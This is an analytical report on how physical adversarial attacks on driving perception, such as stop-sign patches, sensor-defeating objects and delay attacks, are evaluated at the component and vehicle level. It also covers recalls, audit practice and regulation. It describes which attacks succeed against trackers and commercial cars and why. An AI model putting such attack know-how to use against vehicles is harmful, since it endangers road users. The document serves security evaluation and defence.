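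### From a missed frame to a missed stop

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) with a camera that records 20 frames a second. Its detector can recognise the sign from 45 m away, and the car needs 15 m to stop. That leaves the detector 30 m, or about 45 frames, to register the sign. It can be wrong in most of those frames without affecting the driving.

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and covers short gaps between them. It usually starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives these numbers as 4 and 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. If the detector has an independent 20% chance of missing the sign in each frame, it will miss about nine of the 45 frames,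 and the chance of six misses in a row anywhere in them is about 0.2%. If the nine misses are consecutive, the tracker deletes the sign's track.

Trackers cope with scattered errors because the next frame usually corrects them. Fog and stickers stay in place while the car approaches, so they can cause the same error in frame after frame. Wu and colleagues' printed patch hid a stop sign from an undefended detector in every frame between 8 m and 4 m. The tracker then receives the same input as on a road without a sign. Persistence also matters for false detections. The tracker doesn't start a track for a false sign that appears in isolated frames, but it does for one that lasts four frames (a fifth of a second), and the track continues after the false detections stop.

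Software can also reject outputs that are physically implausible, such as a path that would need impossible acceleration. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested models that output a driving path through a crossing. Under attack, the paths often stayed smooth even when they left the lane or overshot the turn, so a check on smoothness alone would have accepted them.

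A second sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of obstacles independently, both miss only 0.25%. If the same fog or object defeats both, they can both miss up to 5%. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which neither sensor detected a specially shaped traffic cone and collisions followed. The rule for combining sensors also matters, because a car that brakes only when both report an obstacle ignores many phantom obstacles but can miss a real one if either sensor is faulty.

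A map that records a stop sign can make the car stop even if the camera misses the sign. But an outdated map can make the car stop for a sign that workers have removed. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving systems, notes that when a Waymo car detects roadworks, it shares the map update with the rest of the fleet. A wrong map entry could spread the same way.

Braking determines how much time the rest of the system has to correct an error. A car at speed $v$ that slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

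$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 m with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). If its detector first finds a stop sign at 30 m, the car can stop in time if it brakes hard, but not if it brakes gently.

Other errors grow as they pass through the system. If a lane detector places the lane slightly too far left, the car steers left, and the next frame shows the road from a worse position. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which small perception errors led to disproportionately large control failures. Delay can also cause crashes. In an attack called SlowTrack, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe, fake objects slowed detection and tracking, causing crashes with a success rate of 95%.

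### Stop-sign attacks on a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed stop signs altered by three attacks, filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away, and ran four detectors on the videos. Then they simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and randomly deleted its detections at the rate they had measured for each stretch of road. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and the speed controller from OpenPilot.

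Across five combinations of attack and detector, the attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never crossed the stop line because of them. The attacks succeeded too rarely at the distances where the car had to register the sign. In one combination, the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 20 m and 15 m, just before a car at 30 mph would have to brake.

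The 45% also exaggerates what the attacks did. The highest rate, 71%, belongs to an attack called RP2 on YOLOv2, an old detector:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0% to 0.1% |

YOLOv2 never detected the sign beyond 20 m, even when it was unaltered. The average attack success rate still counts those distances as successes, and they make up five of the nine distance ranges it covers. Between 20 m and 10 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack reduced detection only within 10 m, where a car at 30 mph can no longer stop in time.

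The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work where they would affect the car, between the farthest point at which the detector finds the sign and the last point at which the car can brake. They also matched the mix of sign sizes to what a camera records on a real approach, where the sign looks small most of the time. Averaged over three attacks, the component score, success per frame, rose from 55% to 74%, while the share of runs in which the car overran the line rose from zero to about 70%. The component score changed much less because it also covers distances where the attack hardly affects the car. Within the critical stretch, success per frame rose from 31% to 69%.

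The original finding of no violations holds only for certain cars and attacks. At 35 mph with hard braking, one of the original attacks never made the car overrun the line under any of three tracker settings. With gentle braking, the same attack did so in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with the settings of Autoware, another driving system. An older attack, which hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt, caused collisions in 47% of runs without being redesigned.

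The simulation may also have underestimated violations. It removed detections independently in each frame, which seldom produces the long runs of misses that cause the tracker to delete a track. Real misses tend to cluster, so an attack with the same average success rate could cause more violations on a road.

### Three attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four commercially available car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They borrowed or rented the cars and do not name the models. One model recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs and one recognises both, giving five functions to attack.

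The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They prepared patches with three published methods, each on two public detectors, and printed them on stop signs and speed-limit signs. This gave six altered signs for each function and 30 combinations in all. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

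| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that recognises both types of sign. Each worked in all three runs, which is the basis for the paper's finding that existing attacks can be 100% reliable against a commercial function. The other four altered stop signs never worked on that car, so the average attack success rate for the function is 33%. FTE, the attack with the best published record, failed against every car.

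The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% reflects changes in both the target and the definition of success. The original papers mostly measured success per frame on research models, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues measured it per approach to the sign on commercial cars. They also ran each combination only three times. An attack that fails all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers think more runs would have changed little, because each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign and the three runs always agreed.

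Driving at 5 mph probably helped the cars detect the sign. An approach from 50 m takes 22 seconds at that speed and less than four at 30 mph, so the camera records about six times as many frames at 5 mph. The tests covered only the display, so they don't show whether a car that reacts to signs would have braked.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They combined the sales of five brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that every model of a brand behaves like the one they drove. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of market coverage and can't serve as a minimum.

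### What happens when a car remembers a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The cars stored both the type of sign and its position until they had passed that place. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. A map can't explain the result, since no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof.

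With this design, which the researchers call spatial memorisation, detecting a sign once can be enough for the car's whole approach to it. An attacker trying to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker trying to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

Memory can't fully explain the low success rate. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The cars' detectors may differ from the public ones the researchers used to prepare the patches.

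### Twenty chances to detect a sign

Suppose an approach contains 20 independent moments at which the car could detect and store a sign. A hiding attack that succeeds at each moment with a 90% chance, and an attack that makes a false sign appear with a 10% chance, then have these overall success rates:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=0.9^{20}\approx 12\%\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 88\%$$

Attacks that hide a sign succeed nine times as often as attacks that make a false one appear when success is measured at single moments. When success is measured over the vehicle's whole approach, the false-sign attacks succeed about seven times as often as the hiding attacks.

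Neighbouring frames are rarely independent, though. Suppose the 20 moments fall into four blocks of five, and every moment in a block has the same result. The attacker then gets only four separate trials, or just one if all 20 moments always have the same result.

| Separate trials in the approach | Hiding a sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

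Correlation therefore makes hiding easier and false signs harder than they would be if frames were independent. The average per frame is the same in every row, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which row applies. The evaluator can find out by repeating the vehicle's approach many times and counting how often the attack succeeds from start to finish.

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose two measures for evaluators who have only frame-by-frame results. They divide the distance $d$ over which the detector can find the sign into $n$ equal stretches. Write $h_i$ for the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which a hiding attack succeeds, $a_i$ for the share in which a false sign appears, $v$ for the car's speed and $t$ for the time the car needs to store a sign. The approach then contains $m=d/(vt)$ chances to store it, and

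$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,m/n}\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{m/n}$$

SysHA is the estimated success rate for hiding a sign, and SysAA is the rate for making one appear. For RP2, the values of $h_i$ over six stretches of 5 m, starting nearest the sign, are 42%, 10%, 24%, 65%, 99.9% and 100%. Their plain average is 57%. At 30 mph, SysHA is about 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign and 2% if it needs half a second. Because multiplying by 100% leaves SysHA unchanged, stretches where the detector would have missed the sign anyway don't inflate it as they do the average.

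Nobody outside the manufacturers knows $t$. The tests showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged SysAA over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. The average for RP2 is 6.6%. For FTE, the success rate falls from 48% per frame to 5.2% on this measure, and for SIB it falls from 87% to 45%. Another version of SIB, which makes false stop signs appear, succeeds in far fewer frames than the hiding version but has a SysAA of 88%, so accounting for memory reverses their ranking.

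Both formulas multiply probabilities as if the events were independent. If errors persist through an approach, SysHA is too low and SysAA is too high. The direction of the effect is reliable, but the exact percentages should be checked against results from whole approaches.

### How much research stops at the component

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems, mostly from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. They found that 74.6% of the attacks and defences had been tested only on the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, 7.4% had any test of the vehicle's behaviour. According to the surveys they consulted, all attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition included equivalent tests.

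They also ran their own simulator comparison of three stop-sign attacks, with a car approaching the signs at five speeds between 10 and 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. All three attacks scored highly against the detector, but RP2 and SIB never made the car overrun the stop line. ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 m, yet made the car overrun the line only at 10 mph.

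ShapeShifter worked at the lowest speed because the slow approach produced enough consecutive misses for the tracker to delete the sign. In a car with sign memory, a slow approach would hinder the attack by giving the car more chances to store the sign. A test at one speed therefore can't establish how an attack will perform at another, even for the same detector.

More recent literature still includes many papers without vehicle-level results. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for work published up to January 2024, found 9,748 papers and kept 21. The search terms were broad and the first cut was by journal and conference, so these totals don't show how rare vehicle-level tests are. In the last step, which gives a better indication, the researchers read 50 papers in full and excluded 29. Some of these had tested an attack only on stored data, and others had run it on a vehicle without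 reporting what the vehicle did.

The 21 remaining papers report collisions, lane departures, stops for phantom objects and similar events, so attacks on components can cause system-level failures. But the collection includes only papers that report such a failure, so it can't show how often attacks cause one. The evidence that attacks often don't cause such failures is also limited, because Ningfei Wang, Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote all three studies of stop-sign attacks described here. Tests by unconnected groups would make the finding more secure.

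### Replay, simulation and track tests

Evaluators have three main ways to look beyond a single output. One is recorded replay, in which they run the software on stored drives. The images are real, and evaluators can reuse the same drive for thousands of tests, with and without an attack. But the recorded car follows its original path whatever the software outputs. If an attack would have made the car swerve in the first second, the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane.

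Sahu and colleagues score attacked driving models in closed-loop simulation, where the software's decisions move the simulated car and the next image shows the view from its new position. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. A car that completes 80% of its route with a factor of 0.6 scores 48, as does a car that an attack stops permanently after 48% of the route without an infraction. Reports should therefore give route completion and the penalty factor separately.

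Simulation is limited because its images and physics are approximations. Shen and colleagues compared stop-sign detection in their simulator with 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign and found an average correlation of 0.75, which they consider sufficient for this kind of test. At that level, the simulated results account for a little over half of the variation in the real ones. Correlation also doesn't reveal a constant bias, such as every sign being easier to detect in the simulator. The comparison covered the detector's output, so it provides little evidence about whether simulated braking matches real braking.

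Track tests use a real car, real sensors and a real sign. They are expensive (Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at $250,000), and researchers can't safely let a car hit a pedestrian. They are also slow, so they yield few results. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs past each sign, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change.

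| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded replay | Many real scenes, exact comparison with and without an attack | The car's decisions don't change what happens next |
| Closed-loop simulation | Dangerous situations, many speeds and settings | Simulated images and physics may be wrong |
| Track test | Checking that an effect occurs in a real car | Few runs in a narrow range of conditions |

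Combining methods can make up for some of these weaknesses. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured detection on real video and fed the resulting error rates into a simulator. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* likewise studies the effects of perception errors without reproducing the attack that would cause them. *MetAdv* (2025) is a test platform that connects a closed-loop simulation to physical vehicles and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks.

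### Which to test first

The reasons for testing components first are mostly practical. An evaluator can run a detector on thousands of images overnight and find which signs, distances and attacks cause errors. When a whole car fails, the cause is harder to find. Wang, Xie and colleagues could only speculate about why one car was so vulnerable, because they couldn't inspect its software. Component results also remain useful when other parts of the car change. If a manufacturer shortens the tracker's memory to save computing time, a weakness that the tracker used to compensate for may start to affect the driving.

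Component scores can lead developers to focus on the wrong errors, which is the case for starting with the whole system. A developer who ranked the three attacks on commercial cars by their published success rates would have defended against FTE first, although it fooled none of the cars. RP2, which had the lowest published rate, fooled one of the cars every time. Testing the detector alone would also miss failures caused by delay or by how the car combines its sensors. With limited time, it makes sense to find out which errors change the car's behaviour before measuring how often they occur.

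The second argument is stronger for deciding what to measure, and the first for doing the measuring. A developer can begin with a simple simulation that deletes or adds detections at different distances and for different durations. For the car in the stop-sign example, this would show that the tracker must have a live track of the sign by the time the car is 15 m away, plus a margin for software delays. The developer can then run the detector and tracker on many recorded approaches and measure the share that meet this requirement, first with unaltered signs and then with attacked ones. Both figures are still component scores, but each failure now corresponds to a stop that the car would miss unless a map or another sensor supplied the sign. The approaches with the worst results are worth repeating in full simulation and, where it is safe, on a track.

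## Judging a deployed driving system

Laboratory and track tests show how a driving model could fail. An evaluator judging a system that already carries passengers also needs to know which failures have occurred on the road and whether anyone caused them deliberately.

### Four levels of evidence

Fernández Llorca et al. sort known weaknesses in driving models into four levels of concreteness, based on how close the evidence comes to a car in ordinary traffic.

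| Level | Where someone has shown the weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | In a type of model that cars use, on an unrelated task | Attacks on face detectors or CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| II | In a model that does a driving task | Graffiti that changes how a classifier reads a sign, objects that hide things from lidar |
| III | In a vehicle or testbed, under safe conditions | A lane-detection backdoor on a small test vehicle, the patches that fooled one of four commercial cars |
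| IV | In a car on the road | A Tesla's crash with a truck, probably an accident |

The CIFAR-10 and commercial-car examples are additions that follow from the definitions. Most published adversarial accuracies belong to levels I and II, because most researchers test only the AI component.

The levels describe the evidence for a weakness, and a high level doesn't mean anyone exploited the weakness. The crash with the truck is at level IV because it happened on the road. A weakness can appear on the road even if no one found it in a laboratory first.

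### Failures on the road in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has investigated nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which cars were using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March, reports that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The second stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA.

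Distribution shift may explain part of this. Glare and dust change the images, but they are common on the road, so Tesla's training data may well have included them. Strong glare also destroys information before it reaches the model, and training can't help a detector find a car in a part of the image that is solid white. NHTSA alleges a defect in the monitor, which should have detected the poor visibility and warned the driver.

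Waymo's driverless cars entered closed construction zones on freeways in at least 13 events. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in July, lists them. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It blamed the May events on software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

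A failure to recognise the zone is consistent with distribution shift, because cones and closure signs make a road look different from most recordings of it. Wrong priorities are a planning fault, and Waymo didn't state how many events each one caused. The 13 events fell on only three days. Cars that run the same software and encounter the same closure tend to make the same mistake, so the events are no more independent than neighbouring frames of one drive.

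In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), again written by Waymo, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it. The police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

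The update itself created a shift in the planning software's inputs by changing the predictions it received. A shift in traffic doesn't explain this failure, since school buses had not changed. A test of the predictor alone could have missed the problem, because the new predictions may well have been more accurate on average.

A driving system can also fail when its perception works correctly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described an empty car that detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road on 20 April, slowed down and kept going. That detection would count as a success in a measure of the detector's benign accuracy. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, which narrowed the operating domain but did not change the decision rule.

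### The record of attacks

As of July 2025, there was no confirmed attack on a deployed driving model. At that time, Fernández Llorca et al. knew of no poisoning incident from the media or earlier research, and no report of a model stolen from an autonomous vehicle. They also wrote that people generally assume that the known failures of vision systems on the road were accidents. NHTSA's summary of the Tesla crashes and Waymo's three recall reports, dated between December 2025 and July 2026, don't mention an attacker either.

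The simplest explanation is that attacks on these models are rare. Fernández Llorca et al. report that security flaws unrelated to AI seem to be more common in practice. Somebody who wants to hurt people with a car has easier methods than designing an adversarial patch, and most patches that researchers tested on commercial cars failed.

Attacks may also go unrecognised. A sticker can be gone before an investigator arrives, and the error it caused looks like an ordinary mistake. Fernández Llorca et al. note that attackers face no penalty for undetectable attacks, particularly when the car doesn't misbehave badly. They also say that any crash is hard to investigate because much of the data is proprietary, reading it often takes the manufacturer's help, and many investigators lack training in automated systems.

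Outsiders see even less than investigators do. *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line, reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas stood still in live lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla redacted the reasons. Tesla itself may also lack complete information. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

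How much the absence of confirmed attacks proves depends on how often somebody would recognise one. Suppose there have been $n$ attacks and investigators recognise each with probability $r$. The chance that none has been confirmed is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If investigators recognise half of all attacks and have confirmed none, there have been at most four, at 95% confidence. If they recognise one in 20, there could have been as many as 58. Nobody has measured $r$, the fraction of attacks that investigators recognise, and it is probably much higher for attacks that kill someone than for those that make a car brake for no reason.

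The evidence fits a low rate of serious attacks better than a high one, because serious crashes attract investigators. It is weak evidence about attacks with minor effects. It also can't be used to predict next year's rate, since one person could publish an adversarial patch that works on a popular car.

Better records would help separate the two explanations. Fernández Llorca et al. report that current event data recorders don't store enough to reconstruct how an automated system behaved. If cars also kept the software version and the raw camera and lidar data from the seconds before an incident, an investigator could run the same model on the recording, then cover a suspicious sticker in the images and run the model again. A change in the output would show that the sticker affected it, but the investigator would still have to find out whether somebody had designed the sticker to fool the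 car.

### What each score supports about cars in use

A benign accuracy of 98% is evidence only about the software version tested, in conditions like those in the test. For example, a test in July 2025 would not have covered the August release involved in the school-bus recall.

Closed freeway lanes are so rare that a component could misread half of them with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. An evaluator making claims about closed lanes needs a separate test set of closures, recorded on many roads and days.

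Adversarial accuracy supports claims only about the stated threat model, not about how often attacks happen. Only a vehicle-level test can show how many of the wrong labels would make the car miss a stop.

A crash-free record doesn't replace measuring benign or adversarial accuracy. If nobody has attacked a fleet, its crash rate doesn't show how it would respond to an attack. Low adversarial accuracy also doesn't show that the fleet is crashing more often today.

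### What an audit report should contain

Fernández Llorca et al. want an audit to check the model's design, its robustness within the larger system, and whether its defences work in that system. The audit report should explain why the auditor chose each attack and what settings it used, give the benign and attacked accuracies and the results of basic sanity checks, and name the vehicle components involved. The table below applies these requirements to an imagined sign classifier and adds a few based on problems described in earlier sections.

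| Item | Entry for an imagined sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Component and version | Version 4.2, with a cryptographic fingerprint that matches the file in the cars |
| Test data | 10,000 signs from 1,200 drives, recorded and labelled by a separate team on streets that are not in the training data |
| Conditions | 70% clear, 20% rain, 10% night fog, with a score for each condition and each sign class |
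| Benign accuracy | 98.0% (95% interval 97.6% to 98.4%) |
| Threat model | Stickers that cover up to a tenth of the sign, made by someone who knows the model and its defences |
| Attacks | Three, with the number of steps, starting points and simulated views for each |
| Adversarial accuracy | 39.2% (95% interval 37.5% to 40.9%), counting signs read correctly under all three attacks |
| Sanity checks | Twice as many steps lowered the score by 0.2 points; stickers over the whole sign lowered it to 0% |
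| Backdoor tests | Two scanners found nothing; the report lists the triggers they can find and their error rates on planted backdoors |
| Vehicle-level results | In 300 simulated approaches, the car missed the stop 0 times with unaltered signs and 66 times with stickers |

The intervals come from resampling whole drives. The adversarial score is still only an upper limit. Even with no missed stops in the 300 clean approaches, the true rate of missed stops could be up to 1%.

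For conditions that reduce visibility, a report should give distances as well as percentages. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, is a useful model. The agency asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with details such as the fog's density. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view is impaired, and how long the driver then waits for an alert. If Tesla had no such figures, it had to explain how it expected performance to differ from that in ideal conditions, and why.

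Detection distances can be compared directly with the distance a car needs to stop. A car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) needs 75 m to stop with hard braking. If its detector finds a stationary vehicle at 150 m in clear air and at 50 m in fog, the car can stop in time only in clear air. A score that counts only whether each vehicle was found could be 100% in both conditions.

### Access, hidden tests and retesting

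Fernández Llorca et al. want any auditor with white-box access to be an independent third party that keeps the model confidential. They warn that white-box attacks can still give a false sense of security if the auditor doesn't adapt them to the model. The auditor should therefore also see the source code of any defence and be able to run modified copies, for example with random resizing switched off.

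Fernández Llorca et al. also recommend running both untargeted and targeted attacks. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out and less likely to work on another model, but they could do more harm.

The exact tests should stay secret, because developers could otherwise tune a model to pass them. Secrecy alone isn't enough if a developer can submit models repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the auditor tests each on 500 hidden images. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of them will score about 92.5% by luck. The auditor can prevent this by limiting submissions, drawing new cases for each one and reporting every result. The auditor can still publish the threat model and the scores, because they don't reveal the test cases.

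Fernández Llorca et al. recommend an audit before deployment and another after every significant model update or advance in attack methods. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Autonomous vehicles and cybersecurity challenges. ENISA recommendations*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also recommends systematic security and robustness assessments because models change over time. A full audit of every small release may take too long, but a developer can at least run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine those that only the old version got right.

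This comparison can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the overall score. Suppose the old predictor got 9,800 of 10,000 scenes right and a new one gets 9,820, but in the 50 scenes with school buses, the number right falls from 49 to 20. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see an improvement of 0.2 percentage points and release the new version. Waymo's recall suggests that the comparison should include the whole car's behaviour, because the fault appeared when new predictions interacted with an older planning feature.

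A software repair also needs to be retested. Waymo finished updating its software for construction zones on 29 June 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

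Waymo then issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. As of 30 November, Waymo had taken its cars off freeways and was still working on a permanent remedy.

The 11 incidents in 40 days after the repair show that it was incomplete. That count isn't comparable with the 13 incidents in 38 days before the repair, because the freeway mileage is missing, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period, and the recalls may cover different kinds of event.

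Replaying the original failures would have been a weak test of the repair. New software that handles all 13 recorded events correctly could still fail at up to 21% of similar closures, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 63% if all events on the same day count as one case. Waymo's recall report doesn't describe how the update was tested, and the company may have used many more scenes. To claim with the same confidence that the software fails at fewer than 1% of closures, a developer would need to test it on about 300 independent closures without an error.

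### Signs that a developer tuned a model to its audit

Developers can guess many of an auditor's attacks because few attack tools are available. Fernández Llorca et al. counted the attacks in public software libraries as of December 2023. The largest library had 41 evasion attacks, and no other had more than 17. Most of the libraries focus on image classification, so an auditor of a lidar detector has even less choice. An auditor who writes a new version of a published attack can introduce errors that make the model look more robust than it is.

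An unexpectedly large drop in accuracy under a new attack is one sign that a model was tuned to the published attacks. Suppose a model scores 60% under the published attacks and 40% under a new one with the same perturbation budget. The new attack might just be stronger, so the auditor should also run it on a second model that was not trained on the published attacks. If that model's accuracy drops only from 45% to 42%, the new attack is not much stronger in general, and the first model probably learned to resist the published attacks specifically.

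A sudden drop in accuracy just beyond the tested attack limit is suspicious. If a classifier scores 58% when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels, but 12% when the limit is 10, its developer probably trained it for the limit of 8. An attacker isn't bound by that limit, and a report that gives the score at only one limit would hide the drop.

The choice of test cases can also inflate a score. The developer may have excluded dusk from the test after poor early results, even though the cars still drive at dusk. Or the developer may have measured benign accuracy on all the images but adversarial accuracy only on an easier subset. In either case, the auditor can add the missing cases and see whether the score falls.

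The audited model may also differ from the one in the cars. If a developer submitted the continuous version of Wu and colleagues' patch defence for audit but installed the faster, weaker one, the published score would not apply to the cars on the road. Auditors should therefore test software taken from a production car.

None of these signs proves that anyone cheated. A small team may have used one library's default settings because it didn't know better. Either way, the auditor has to repeat the measurement with different attacks, budgets and cases before relying on the score.

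### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring scores for both benign and adversarial accuracy. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't define adversarial accuracy or set a minimum for it.

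The EU's AI Act applies to cars only indirectly, because it leaves them, like some other products, under their own legislation. Before selling a new type of car in the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, which means that an authority has checked the design against the vehicle rules. When the European Commission writes new detailed rules for AI safety components in cars, it must take Article 15 and the Act's related requirements into account. Manufacturers have to meet those requirements only once the vehicle rules include them.

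Fernández Llorca et al. point out another problem with the term "safety component". The AI Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, which would cover nearly all of an autonomous car's driving software. EU machinery law uses a narrower definition, which requires that the product can work without the component. Almost none of the components that keep an autonomous car safe meet that condition, because the car can't drive without them. Fernández Llorca et al. want a clear statement of which AI systems count as safety components, and in which uses.

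UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of the whole vehicle. Manufacturers must assess risks, test their protections, monitor attacks on their vehicles and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't prescribe evasion or backdoor tests for learned models, so a manufacturer will measure adversarial accuracy only if its risk assessment shows a need for it. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved.

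EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to collect data from cars in service to check that the system remains safe and to identify new risks. These data could reveal a fall in benign performance as traffic or software changes. They are less useful for detecting attacks, which may be too rare to appear in the data or may look like ordinary errors. As adopted in 2022, the regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. That target applies to the vehicle, and no formula converts it into a required accuracy for a sign classifier.

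UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on broader rules for automated driving systems. A new UN regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after governments receive formal notice, so rules adopted in June could not become binding before about January 2027.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an industry specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It gives guidance on setting safety requirements for an AI component, managing its data and assembling evidence that the component meets those requirements. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, and it leaves the target values to the developer.

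None of these texts sets a minimum benign or adversarial accuracy for a driving component. A single legal minimum for adversarial accuracy would be hard to write while researchers disagree about what someone attacking a car can change. If a law required 60% adversarial accuracy but did not specify the threat model, a manufacturer could pass by testing with changes so small that they would fool almost no model.
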